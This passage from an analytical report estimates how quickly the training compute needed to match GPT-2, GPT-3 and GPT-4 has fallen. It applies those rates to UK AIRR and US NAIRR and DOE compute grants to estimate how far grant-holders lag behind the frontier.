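- Nanochat uses its chips about 4 times as fully, at 46% of peak against 11% for GPT-2.

Only the factor of 22 belongs in *a*. Over seven years, that is a fall by a factor of 1.6 a year. The token count could be wrong by a factor of three either way, which would put the annual factor between 1.3 and 1.8. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also estimates 1.6, using different data.

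That post divides the fall in cost from 2019 to llm.c differently, into factors of 10 for cheaper chips, 3 for fewer operations and about 2.25 for the remainder. But it uses the H100's 8-bit speed. At the 16-bit speed, cheaper chips account for a factor of 5.5 and the remainder is 4 to 5, close to the fourfold gain in chip use above. Grant-holders can't expect that gain again, because a conversion at 35% of peak speed already assumes it.

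Much of the saving in operations came from repeating the training text fewer times. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same text about ten times. Karpathy's 2024 run matched it on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, with a single pass over fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered web text. The *Dark Energy* post puts the gain from better text alone at only 2 to 4 times. Still, nanochat's largest recent gain, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came from switching to a dataset Nvidia had prepared.

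### Catching up quickly, then slowly

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a fixed accuracy at predicting web text, using eight H100s. Contestants may change almost anything except the data. The baseline was llm.c's time of 45 minutes in May 2024. According to METR (2026), 36 people had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. An AI system from the company Recursive later cut the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to AI Engineer (2026).

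A 31-fold gain in under two years is nearly sevenfold a year, far above 1.6, but the pace was very uneven. Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's own notes, lists a time of 2.99 minutes by mid-January 2025, a 15-fold gain in less than eight months. The next 14 months brought a further gain of about 2.1-fold, or a little under twofold a year.

METR's breakdown of where the ideas came from explains the difference. Techniques that contestants took directly from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest 1.6. Most early records came from updating an old design. A university group that starts from old code can expect a similar one-time jump, followed by much slower gains.

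Some of these gains carry over to larger models. When Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, scaled the October 2024 version up to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the full GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233 instead of $576. This 2.5-fold saving was smaller than the gain on the small model, where the same code was more than three times as fast as llm.c. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale at all. Muon, a method from the contest for updating a model's parameters, did scale and was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models.

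Even the smallest public compute grants are large enough to train a model that matches GPT-2. A grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would be enough for about 600 of nanochat's March runs.

### GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1e23 FLOP. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that used about the same training compute, according to Epoch AI. The newer model scores about 85% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, compared with 44% for GPT-3.

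To convert a higher score at equal compute into a yearly rate, Epoch AI looked at how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's models that do not reason before answering. It used this trend to estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach gpt-oss-20b's score. Spreading the difference over the intervening years suggests that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

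Over five years, the two ends of that range imply that somebody could have matched GPT-3 in August 2025 with 37 times less compute or with 4,300 times less. The second figure would be about 7e19 FLOP, less than twice what nanochat needs to match GPT-2, and I don't find it credible. A rate of 3 would give about 1e21 FLOP, or 800 GPU-hours, which is at least imaginable.

The two models used their compute very differently. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for any token. With about a fiftieth of GPT-3's active parameters, it could train on up to fifty times as much text for the same number of operations. It also reasons at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that training a model to reason cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. If all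 of that gain applied here, the remaining progress would be a factor of 1.3 to 3.2 a year. Probably less of it applied, since MMLU mostly tests knowledge.

Microsoft's Phi-2, released in December 2023, had already beaten GPT-3 with 14 times less compute, scoring about 56% on MMLU. It has 2.7 billion parameters, and Microsoft reported training it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.3e22 FLOP. The compute needed to match GPT-3 therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.1 a year, and other models may well have matched it with even less. Microsoft used 96 A100 chips for 14 days, equivalent to a grant of 10,000 to 18,000 H100-hours, depending on how fully the team used its chips. But Phi-2 learned partly from text written by GPT-3.5, which did not exist in 2020.

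### GPT-4

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which beat the original GPT-4 with far less compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that its final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about 3.5e24 FLOP, a sixth of the 2.1e25 used for GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. This implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of 2.7 a year.

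That is a minimum, because DeepSeek-V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4. DeepSeek presented it as comparable to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77 and the original GPT-4 scores 1.60. By their estimate of how capability grows with compute, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 2.7 times as much. Counting the extra capability raises the total gain from 6-fold to about 16-fold, and the yearly fall in the compute needed to 4.8-fold.

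DeepSeek-V3 is also a good check on the assumption that training runs reach 35% of a chip's peak speed. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Those two numbers alone give 3.3e24 FLOP, which is 33% of what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak in the reported hours. The same calculation gives 35% for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100-hours. The assumption fits these two large, well-documented runs, though a small team may do worse.

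Llama 3.1 405B also beat the original GPT-4, five months before DeepSeek-V3 did, but it took eleven times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. Using Llama as the match for GPT-4 would suggest no progress in reducing compute, since Meta used more than OpenAI had. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's lower compute use to its mixture-of-experts design, a more compact form of attention (how a model relates the words in a text to one another) and lower-precision arithmetic. The most valuable of these methods work best at large scale, so a team with a hundredth of DeepSeek's compute should not expect the same reduction.

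Among models with a usable compute figure, the one that came close to GPT-4 with the least compute is probably gpt-oss-20b. It scored 85% on MMLU, about a point below GPT-4's 86%, and was released 2.4 years later using about 67 times less compute. That means the compute needed fell by a factor of nearly 6 a year. The match is partial, however. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b answered about 7% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 23% for OpenAI's closed model o4-mini.

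| Original model | Later model | Compute, original and later (FLOP) | Years between | Fall per year | H100-hours for the later run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | nanochat, January 2026 | 9e20, 4e19 | 7 | 1.6 | 24 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Phi-2, December 2023 | 3.1e23, 2.3e22 | 3.5 | at least 2.1 | 10,000–18,000 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 2.1e25, 3.5e24 | 1.8 | at least 2.7 | 2.8 million |
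| GPT-4, on MMLU only | gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | 2.1e25, 3.1e23 | 2.4 | about 6 | 250,000 |

A project with 800,000 GPU-hours has enough compute for about three training runs the size of gpt-oss-20b's, but not for DeepSeek-V3's final run. To reproduce gpt-oss-20b, the team would also need to know how OpenAI trained it.

### Applying the lag formula to past dates

The same models can be used to test the lag formula by substituting each model's compute for the grant and taking the frontier on the model's release date from the fivefold line.

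| Model and compute | Predicted lag at *a* = 3 | at *a* = 10 | at *a* = 60 | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat, 4e19 | 6.4 years | 4.4 | 3.0 | 7 (GPT-2) |
| Phi-2, 2.3e22 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | under 3.5 (better than GPT-3) |
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.5e24 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 (GPT-4o) |
| gpt-oss-20b, 3.1e23 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.4 (GPT-4, on MMLU) |

At a rate of 10, nanochat's budget should have matched the frontier of 2021, a year after GPT-3. But Karpathy compares talking to nanochat to talking to a kindergartener. A high rate therefore gives badly wrong predictions for very small budgets over long periods, so I would not use 10 for a grant of a few hundred GPU-hours.

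DeepSeek-V3 did better than even the highest rate predicts. It also shows how much a yearly rate depends on the choice of target. The compute needed to match the target fell by a factor of 2.7 a year for GPT-4, but by more than 100 a year for GPT-4o, with frontier compute taken from the same line. The GPT-4o figure is so high because annualising from a seven-month gap magnifies any error in the compute estimates. Scher's rate of 60 comes partly from pairs of models with similarly short gaps.

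How far gpt-oss-20b lagged behind the frontier depends on what is measured. On MMLU it was 2.4 years behind, half a year more than the middle estimate. OpenAI described it as similar on common benchmarks to o3-mini, its reasoning model from January 2025, which would make the lag about six months. This fits the earlier evidence that models trained on small budgets catch up on skills sooner than on broad knowledge.

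If the true value for an able team is closer to 5 than to 10, a grant of 1e24 FLOP in December 2026 would leave the team 2.6 years behind the frontier instead of 2.2. The historical matches fit 5 somewhat better than 10.

### Where the matches mislead

Published GPU-hours usually count only the successful run. Prime Intellect, a company that set AI agents to work on the speedrun, used about 14,000 H200 hours over some 10,000 runs to improve a record run that takes eight chips less than two minutes. GPU-hours also leave out labour, and METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% off the speedrun time takes very roughly $2,500 of human work. A grant-holder who copies a published recipe avoids most of this experimentation and labour, but OpenAI did not publish the recipe for gpt-oss-20b, and DeepSeek's report leaves out much of what its engineers had learned from earlier models.

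Stronger models may also have helped. Phi-2 certainly had such help, and OpenAI could use its own more capable models when it trained gpt-oss-20b. A grant-holder without access to a stronger model should expect the compute needed to match a past frontier model to fall more slowly than in these cases.

Models that match on one test can differ widely on others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts and worse on one that involves images, while some of Google's models show the reverse. The *Dark Energy* post raises a similar doubt about the GPT-2 comparison, because the filtered text in Karpathy's 2024 run may resemble the HellaSwag questions more closely than ordinary web text does.

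One bias works in the opposite direction and can make the fall look slower than it is. A match happens only when someone chooses to train a model of the right size, which may be long after it became possible. Few developers with a serious budget aim for the level of a model several years old, and Karpathy is unusual in having tried. If someone with his skill had attempted a low-budget GPT-3 in 2025, the fall for that model might look much steeper than 2.1 a year.

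## The United Kingdom: grants of 10,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours

The British programme is the AI Research Resource (AIRR). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, handles most of the applications. Successful applicants get between 10,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours. The smallest grant is about what Microsoft used to train Phi-2, and the largest is half of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run used.

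At the middle efficiency rate, a team that used its whole grant on one successful training run would be 3.3 years behind the frontier in December 2026 with the smallest grant and 2.0 years behind with the largest. For the largest grant, 2.5 years is a fairer estimate because of quotas and failed runs.

### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

Most of the computing comes from Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine that the University of Bristol switched on in full in July 2025. Each of its 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips combines a CPU with an H100-class GPU, so the conversion of 1.25e18 FLOP per hour applies directly. If every chip ran for a whole year, the machine would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours. It ranked eleventh among the world's supercomputers in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026).

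The second machine was Dawn at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel GPUs, according to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. In *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) promised £36 million for newer AMD chips at Cambridge by that spring. The resulting machine, Zenith, opened to its first users in August, and UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith in its calls on 15 October.

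The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* describes nodes of eight AMD MI355X chips but does not give the number of nodes. The supercomputer ranking TOP500 lists a Cambridge machine with these chips and 156,672 cores. Each node has 128 processor cores, and TOP500 counts another 256 for each AMD chip, so a node has 2,176 cores and the machine has 72 nodes and 576 chips. Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new TOP500 systems* treats this entry and a second Cambridge one as parts of Zenith. One of them may instead be Sunrise, a fusion-research machine with the same architecture, so Zenith's size is uncertain.

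The AMD chips are faster than Isambard-AI's. *SUNRISE*, from the UK's fusion agency UKAEA, lists 672 chips with a combined speed of 6.76 exaflops, or about 10,000 trillion operations per second per chip. That speed is consistent with 4-bit arithmetic, and the 16-bit equivalent is a quarter of it, 2,500 trillion, which is two and a half times the H100's speed. UKRI awards the same number of hours on either machine, so a team that uses Zenith equally well gets two and a half times the compute, which shortens its lag by about three months at the middle rate.

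It is less clear whether a small team could use Zenith equally well. Cambridge's guide says that code written for Nvidia chips generally runs unchanged. However, one common launcher for training jobs does not yet work across more than one node, so larger jobs need a different one.

### The access routes

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them | Who can apply | Total budget and status |
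|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 10,000 | 3 months | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | open all year |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | UK-registered businesses, small and medium-sized | open all year |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | as Gateway | 2 million hours, closed January 2026 |
| AI for Science | 200,000–1 million | 6 months | as Gateway | 8 million hours, closed |
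| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | as Gateway | 8 million hours, closed July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI | up to 1 million | varies | start-ups that the government's Sovereign AI fund selects | budget doubled June 2026 |

The government's *AIRR Innovator route UKRI guidance* lists charities, research institutes and NHS bodies among "other organisations". For the larger routes, a university project's leader must be a lecturer or someone of equivalent rank.

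The two small routes, Gateway and Rapid Access, are quick. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one official reviews each Gateway application, and UKRI allocates time every fortnight, giving priority to people who have never used the machines. For Rapid Access, UKRI aims to get a business onto the machine within two weeks. On both routes, a project that has used 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%, which raises the ceiling to 15,000 hours for Gateway and 30,000 for Rapid Access.

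UKRI is more careful with bigger grants. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, a team on the Innovator route without an earlier small award must show that its plan works, for example by using 10,000 hours, before it gets its full allocation. In the *AI open access call*, the largest public route, applicants scored each other's proposals, and UKRI could use a partial lottery to choose among the good ones. Projects had to fit one of the government's science priority areas, which include fusion, medical research and engineering biology.

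Unlike university projects, companies also have to spend their own money. Under subsidy rules, free compute may cover at most 70% of a small company's costs for industrial research, and 45% for work closer to a product. DSIT's *New backing for open-source AI builders* (2026) values 160,000 AIRR hours at a little over £500,000, or about £3 an hour. At that price, 1.4 million hours are worth £4.4 million. A small company receiving them would have to spend at least £1.9 million of its own on staff and other costs for industrial research, or £5.3 million for work closer to a product.

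### Who got the time

Isambard-AI served around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). Even if the machine had run without a break, the average project could have used at most 48,000 GPU-hours, which is below the minimum for an Innovator grant. Salmon reports that an early evaluation by the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities across Isambard-AI and Dawn.

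Allocations were very small during the machine's trial phase. In the first half of 2025, almost 60 projects shared about 100,000 hours on the first 168 chips, or about 1,700 hours each, according to TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025).

Each UKRI call has a stated budget, which limits the number of large awards. The 8 million hours for Open Access would cover five projects at the full 1.4 million, or 160 at the minimum. The Innovator budget covers between 13 and 40 projects. The range in UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* implies between 8 and 40 for AI for Science. The three calls total 18 million hours, a little over a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

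The Sovereign AI fund, a £500 million government venture fund, made its first awards in April 2026. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* names six start-ups that received compute: Prima Mente, Doubleword, Cosine, Cursive, Odyssey and Twig. Each could have up to 1 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) puts requests from the next 200 or so applicants at over 67 million GPU-hours in three months, about 1.4 times the yearly capacity of Isambard-AI.

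Few of the projects that Bristol describes put all their hours into one large model. A finance group used 50,000 hours to train more than 600 forecasting models, about 80 hours each. A project to map air pollution needed eight chips for two days. A group studying human movement in video had used 180,000 hours. The closest to a conventional language-model project is UK-LLM at University College London, which builds models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish and has used more than half a million hours. That is about twice the compute used to train gpt-oss-20b, though the group has used it to study how models generalise as well as to train them.

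Bristol reports that Prima Mente used its award of a million GPU-hours for a 100-billion-parameter biology model and 80 trillion tokens of data. At six operations per parameter per token, training would take 4.8e25 FLOP, or 38 million GPU-hours. Either the model activates only 2 or 3% of its parameters at a time, or the company did not train on all 80 trillion tokens, or it had a great deal of other compute.

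### From hours to years

The table below applies the lag formula to each size of grant. It assumes the whole grant goes into one run, which ends in December 2026 and uses that month's best methods.

| GPU-hours | FLOP | Lag at *a* = 3 | at *a* = 10 | at *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (Gateway) | 1.3e22 | 4.8 years | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 20,000 (Rapid Access) | 2.5e22 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 50,000 (smallest Innovator or Open Access) | 6.3e22 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
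| 150,000 (largest Innovator) | 1.9e23 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 million (Sovereign AI) | 1.3e24 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 million (largest Open Access) | 1.8e24 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The largest grant is 140 times the smallest, but at the middle rate it is only 1.3 years closer to the frontier. The next table gives the date each lag corresponds to and roughly which model led at that time. PaLM was Google's largest language model of 2022, GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's update to GPT-4, and o1, previewed in September 2024, was OpenAI's first reasoning model.

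| GPU-hours | *a* = 3 | *a* = 10 | *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | March 2022, just before PaLM | August 2023, GPT-4 | September 2024, o1 preview |
| 20,000 | June 2022, PaLM | October 2023, GPT-4 | October 2024, o1 preview |
| 50,000 | October 2022, PaLM | January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo | December 2024, o1 |
| 150,000 | March 2023, GPT-4 | May 2024, GPT-4o | February 2025, Grok 3 |
| 1 million | November 2023, GPT-4 Turbo | October 2024, o1 preview | June 2025, Claude Opus 4 |
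| 1.4 million | January 2024, GPT-4 Turbo | November 2024, o1 | July 2025, Grok 4 |

The top rows are too optimistic at a rate of 10. Based on GPT-4's estimated compute, repeating GPT-4 in December 2026 would take about 270,000 GPU-hours at a rate of 3, 40,000 at a rate of 5, and 3,000 at a rate of 10. Reaching 3,000 would require an 80-fold drop in 16 months from the 250,000 GPU-hours that gpt-oss-20b took in August 2025.

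At a rate of 5, which fits the past matches better, a Gateway project is 4.0 years behind, matching the frontier at about the time ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The largest Open Access project is 2.5 years behind instead of 2.0. The rate of 60 is doubtful for the whole table.

### What a year of 160 chips can do

The largest grant, 1.4 million GPU-hours over 12 months, is enough to run 160 chips continuously, or 3% of Isambard-AI. Used over six months, it would run 320 chips. A Gateway grant is enough to run four or five chips for three months.

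A team would prefer to save up its hours and use them in a short burst on many chips, because a model that takes a year to train uses methods that are a year old when it is finished. UKRI sets usage quotas over the life of each Open Access project to keep access fair and predictable, which limit such bursts. Finishing a 1.4-million-hour run in two months would take almost a thousand chips, or 18% of the machine. UKRI also reserves the right to pause any project when a high-priority project or an urgent national need requires the machine.

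Suppose the quota spreads the hours evenly and a team fixes its methods when the final run starts. A final run that lasts a fraction τ of the year gets only that fraction of the grant, and its methods are τ years old at the end. Together these have the same effect as a grant smaller by a factor of

a^τ / τ

This factor is smallest when τ = 1 / ln *a*. At an efficiency rate of 10, the best run takes a little over five months, and the rest of the year goes to tests and failed attempts. The grant is then worth about a sixth of its nominal size, and the lag rises from 2.0 to 2.5 years, back to GPT-4o. At a rate of 3, the best run takes 11 months and the lag rises from 2.9 to 3.3 years. At a rate of 60, it takes three months and the lag rises from 1.4 to 1.8 years.

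The assumption is slightly pessimistic, since a team can improve its data or post-training during the main run. But the calculation also optimistically assumes that the final run succeeds the first time, and it leaves out the tenfold handicap of a less experienced team. At the middle rate, that handicap would put the largest grant 3.1 years behind the frontier.

That handicap should be smaller for the winners of large grants than for the average applicant, because the government selects for experience. The Open Access criteria include previous use of GPUs and evidence that the research needs more of them. An earlier pilot, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers*, asked for teams that had done frontier AI research and whose progress was limited by compute rather than expertise. In a survey by the consultancy Technopolis, reported by Salmon, almost half of users also had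 access to local or private clusters, and national facilities supplied just under a third of the compute that academics used. A university group with its own machines could run its tests there and save the grant for the final run, although quotas would still limit how quickly it could use the hours.

### The whole machine on one run

If the government gave all of Isambard-AI to one project for a year, the project would have 47.7 million GPU-hours, or 6.0e25 FLOP. That is 34 times the largest Open Access grant, almost three times what OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about an eighth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Under the formula, the lag in December 2026 would be 1.6 years at a rate of 3, 1.1 years at a rate of 10 and 0.8 years at a rate of 60.

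The last two numbers are uncertain because they correspond to models newer than Grok 4. At a rate of 10, the machine could supply about three times the compute needed to match Grok 4 in December 2026, but at a rate of 3 it would fall short by almost half.

This holds only for a team that could use the methods of December 2026 throughout. A run that took the whole year would have started with the methods of December 2025, when matching Grok 4 still took 1.9e26 FLOP at the middle rate, three times what the machine can do in a year. The lag would then be 1.7 years, so the team would match the frontier of March 2025, shortly after Grok 3 came out. The 576 AMD chips that probably belong to Zenith would add about 27% more compute and shorten the lag by about three weeks.

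At the middle rate, giving one project the UK's entire public AI capacity would bring it about a year closer to the frontier than the largest grant does, but would displace around a thousand others. The government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, but any one project's share will depend on how many others are waiting. London Economics already sees signs that limited capacity is holding back demand, and applicants have requested more time than was available in every call for Isambard-AI so far.

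## The United States: many small awards and a few large machines

Researchers in the United States can get free AI computing from two main sources. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) supports hundreds of projects a year, mostly with modest awards. The Department of Energy (DOE) gives about 130 teams a year much more computing time, on some of the world's fastest computers. Its largest award for AI training in 2026 is about 15 million H100-hours, eleven times the largest British grant.

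At the middle efficiency rate, a NAIRR award of 5,000 hours would leave its holder 3.8 years behind the frontier in December 2026. The big DOE award, which provides ten thousand times as much compute, would leave its holder 1.4 years behind.

### NAIRR, from pilot to operations centre

NAIRR combines machines at universities and government laboratories with computing time, credits and software that companies donate. The pilot started in 2024, and its first 35 projects received computing time that May, according to DOE's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024). Reviewers had liked 50 proposals, but the pilot lacked the capacity to support them all, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*.

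The National Science Foundation (NSF), which coordinates the programme, now counts more than 800 projects and more than 25 private partners. In September 2026 it announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a permanent service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and their staff will run the application portal, coordinate the organisations that supply the machines, and train users.

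*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists four kinds of award. A start-up award gives a team a capped amount of time on one machine for up to three months, with a decision within two weeks. A research award lasts up to 12 months and requires a three-page proposal, read by at least two reviewers. Classroom awards are for courses, and "deep partnerships" let a team work closely with a company on that company's terms. All users must work in the United States, and research teams must make their results public.

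Research awards have no fixed ceiling, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A committee with a member from every provider matches projects to machines and can change the amount awarded. The programme's largest cluster of H100-class chips, Vista in Texas, has 608 of them. Even a project that got all of Vista for a year would have 5.3 million GPU-hours and, at the middle rate, would be 1.7 years behind the frontier.

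Ordinary awards are far smaller. David Baker, a Nobel laureate who designs proteins at the University of Washington, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. Lonestar's AI chips are A100s, so the award is about 2e21 FLOP if each hour is for one chip. If each hour is for a four-chip server, the award is four times as large and the lag is about four months shorter.

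*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request for applicants, labeled "excellent". It asks for 50,000 A100-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another type of chip, to train about 200 models. Each model takes roughly 500 A100-hours, or 2e20 FLOP, about five times the compute of nanochat. The size of such an award is therefore a poor guide to the size of any model trained with it.

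The machines' capacity limits the average award. In early 2026 NAIRR's federally funded clusters had 1,360 H100-class chips, enough for 11.9 million GPU-hours a year, and their A100s would add about a fifth. With about 350 new projects a year, the average could not exceed roughly 41,000 H100-hours. The real figure must be well below that, because other programmes use the same machines. Company donations don't raise this limit much. Voltage Park, a cloud provider, pledged a million H100-hours to the entire pilot, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). Three larger offers, from Nvidia, Amazon and Google, were paused in January 2026.

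### The Department of Energy's awards

DOE runs two programmes for very large projects. The larger, Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE), allocates 60% of the available time on the leading machines at Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories and is open to researchers anywhere in the world. For 2026 it chose 75 projects from 143 proposals, which together requested more than 141 million node-hours, according to OLCF (2026), which runs Oak Ridge's machines. The usual award is 500,000 to 1 million node-hours, though exceptional proposals can get more (ExecutiveGov, *DOE INCITE Program Opens 2026 Call for Proposals for Advanced Computing Access*).

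The other programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects in 2025, an average of about 680,000 each, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

To compare these awards with GPU-hours, one has to know what a node contains. Argonne's Aurora has 63,744 Intel GPUs, as 01net's *Argonne and partners celebrate Aurora supercomputer's impact on science* reports, in 10,624 nodes of six. Intel rates each GPU at about 839 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At the usual 35% of peak, one node-hour gives

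6 × 839e12 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 6.3e18 FLOP

or about five H100-hours. Oak Ridge's older flagship is confusingly named Frontier. Each of its nodes has four AMD chips rated at 383 trillion operations per second, so a node-hour there gives 1.9e18 FLOP, or about one and a half H100-hours.

The largest AI-training award in INCITE (2026), the programme's list for the year, went to AuroraGPT, an Argonne project to build language models for science. It received 3 million node-hours on Aurora and 75,000 on Polaris, a smaller machine with four A100s per node. The Aurora time comes to 1.9e25 FLOP, and Polaris adds less than 1%. The project had 770,000 Aurora node-hours in 2025, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Even the 2026 award is only about 3% of what Aurora could supply in a year.

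| Award | H100-hours | FLOP | Lag at *a* = 3 | at *a* = 10 | at *a* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, 5,000 A100-hours | 1,600 | 2.0e21 | 5.4 years | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| NAIRR model request, 50,000 A100-hours | 16,000 | 2.0e22 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| INCITE, 500,000 node-hours on Frontier | 770,000 | 9.7e23 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| INCITE, 1 million node-hours on Aurora | 5.1 million | 6.3e24 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
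| AuroraGPT | 15 million | 1.9e25 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

At a rate of 5, the 5,000-hour award is 4.6 years behind and AuroraGPT is 1.7 years behind. I would not put much weight on the top row at rates above 5, because high rates did so badly for nanochat.

AuroraGPT's award is almost exactly the compute needed to match Grok 4 in December 2026 at the middle rate. But the team plans to divide it among data preparation, testing and a series of models from 8 billion to over 400 billion parameters. If it used the whole award for one run, it would face the same trade-off as the British grant-holders between a long run and up-to-date methods, and the lag would rise to about 1.9 years. Aurora's Intel chips are also less familiar to people who train language models, so 35% of peak may be generous. Reaching only half of that would add another two months to the lag.

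Other INCITE teams want specialised models. One at the University of Michigan has a million Aurora node-hours for models of materials, and one at Oak Ridge has 650,000 on Frontier for a model of turbulence. The lag formula fits these projects poorly because turbulence modelling, for example, may have no commercial frontier to measure a lag against.

### Two machines that opened in November 2026

Lux, at Oak Ridge, is DOE's first machine dedicated to the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme that President Trump launched in November 2025. Oak Ridge's published speeds imply about 4,030 AMD MI355X chips, the type in Cambridge's Zenith, in 504 nodes of eight, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. Its peak is 20 exaflops (20e18 operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic, so about 10 exaflops in 16-bit, or 2.5e15 per chip. Oak Ridge expects to deliver 3.5 million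 node-hours a year. If one training run had all of them, it would get

3.5e6 × 8 × 2.5e15 × 0.35 × 3,600 ≈ 8.8e25 FLOP

That is four times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. By the formula, the lag in December 2026 would be 1.5 years at a rate of 3, 1.0 at 10 and 0.7 at 60.

Only the first of these is based on published figures, because a lag under about 1.4 years refers to a model newer than Grok 4. If frontier compute only doubled between Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, as the New York Times count for Astra suggests, the middle lag for Lux would be 0.9 years instead of 1.0. The same caution applies to the two lowest figures in the table's last column (1.2 and 1.0 years), and marginally to AuroraGPT's 1.4 years at the middle rate.

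The 1.0 figure is also optimistic, for the same reason as with Isambard-AI. A run that used a year of Lux's time and December 2026 methods throughout would finish in late 2027 with a model at the level of the late-2025 frontier, which would be two years old by then.

FOX 7 Austin's *UT Austin launches Horizon, the nation's most powerful academic supercomputer* reports that Horizon, at the University of Texas at Austin, gives its first users 4,000 GPUs and ranks 24th in the world. The next phase, due in 2027, will add ordinary processors. The GPUs are Nvidia Blackwells, which are about as fast as AMD's MI355X in 16-bit arithmetic. If Horizon is available for the same share of the year as Lux (79%), it could also supply close to 9e25 FLOP, and its lags behind the frontier would be the same as Lux's.

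Many projects will share each machine. Horizon serves every field of science that the NSF funds, from earthquakes to astronomy. Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, which has 297 projects in its first year, though not all of them will use Lux. If one project got all of that half, it would be 1.2 years behind the frontier at the middle rate. Oak Ridge sells the other half for proprietary work, with a minimum purchase of 175,000 node-hours per six months. That minimum is 1.4 million chip-hours, as many as the largest British grant, but on chips two and a half times as fast. Five customers buying the minimum would fill the commercial half.

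### Why awards stay separate

AuroraGPT's award is larger than the total computing NAIRR's 1,360 H100-class chips could do in a year. Those chips could not all work together on one model, because they are split among five clusters of between 80 and 608, and a large training run needs its chips on one fast network so they can constantly exchange results. The rest of the programme's hardware is a mixture of older Nvidia chips and specialised processors from companies such as Cerebras, Intel and Groq, and code written for one type often needs reworking for another. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that Summit, which its operators expected to retire that October, was the only NAIRR machine that could support very large-scale training.

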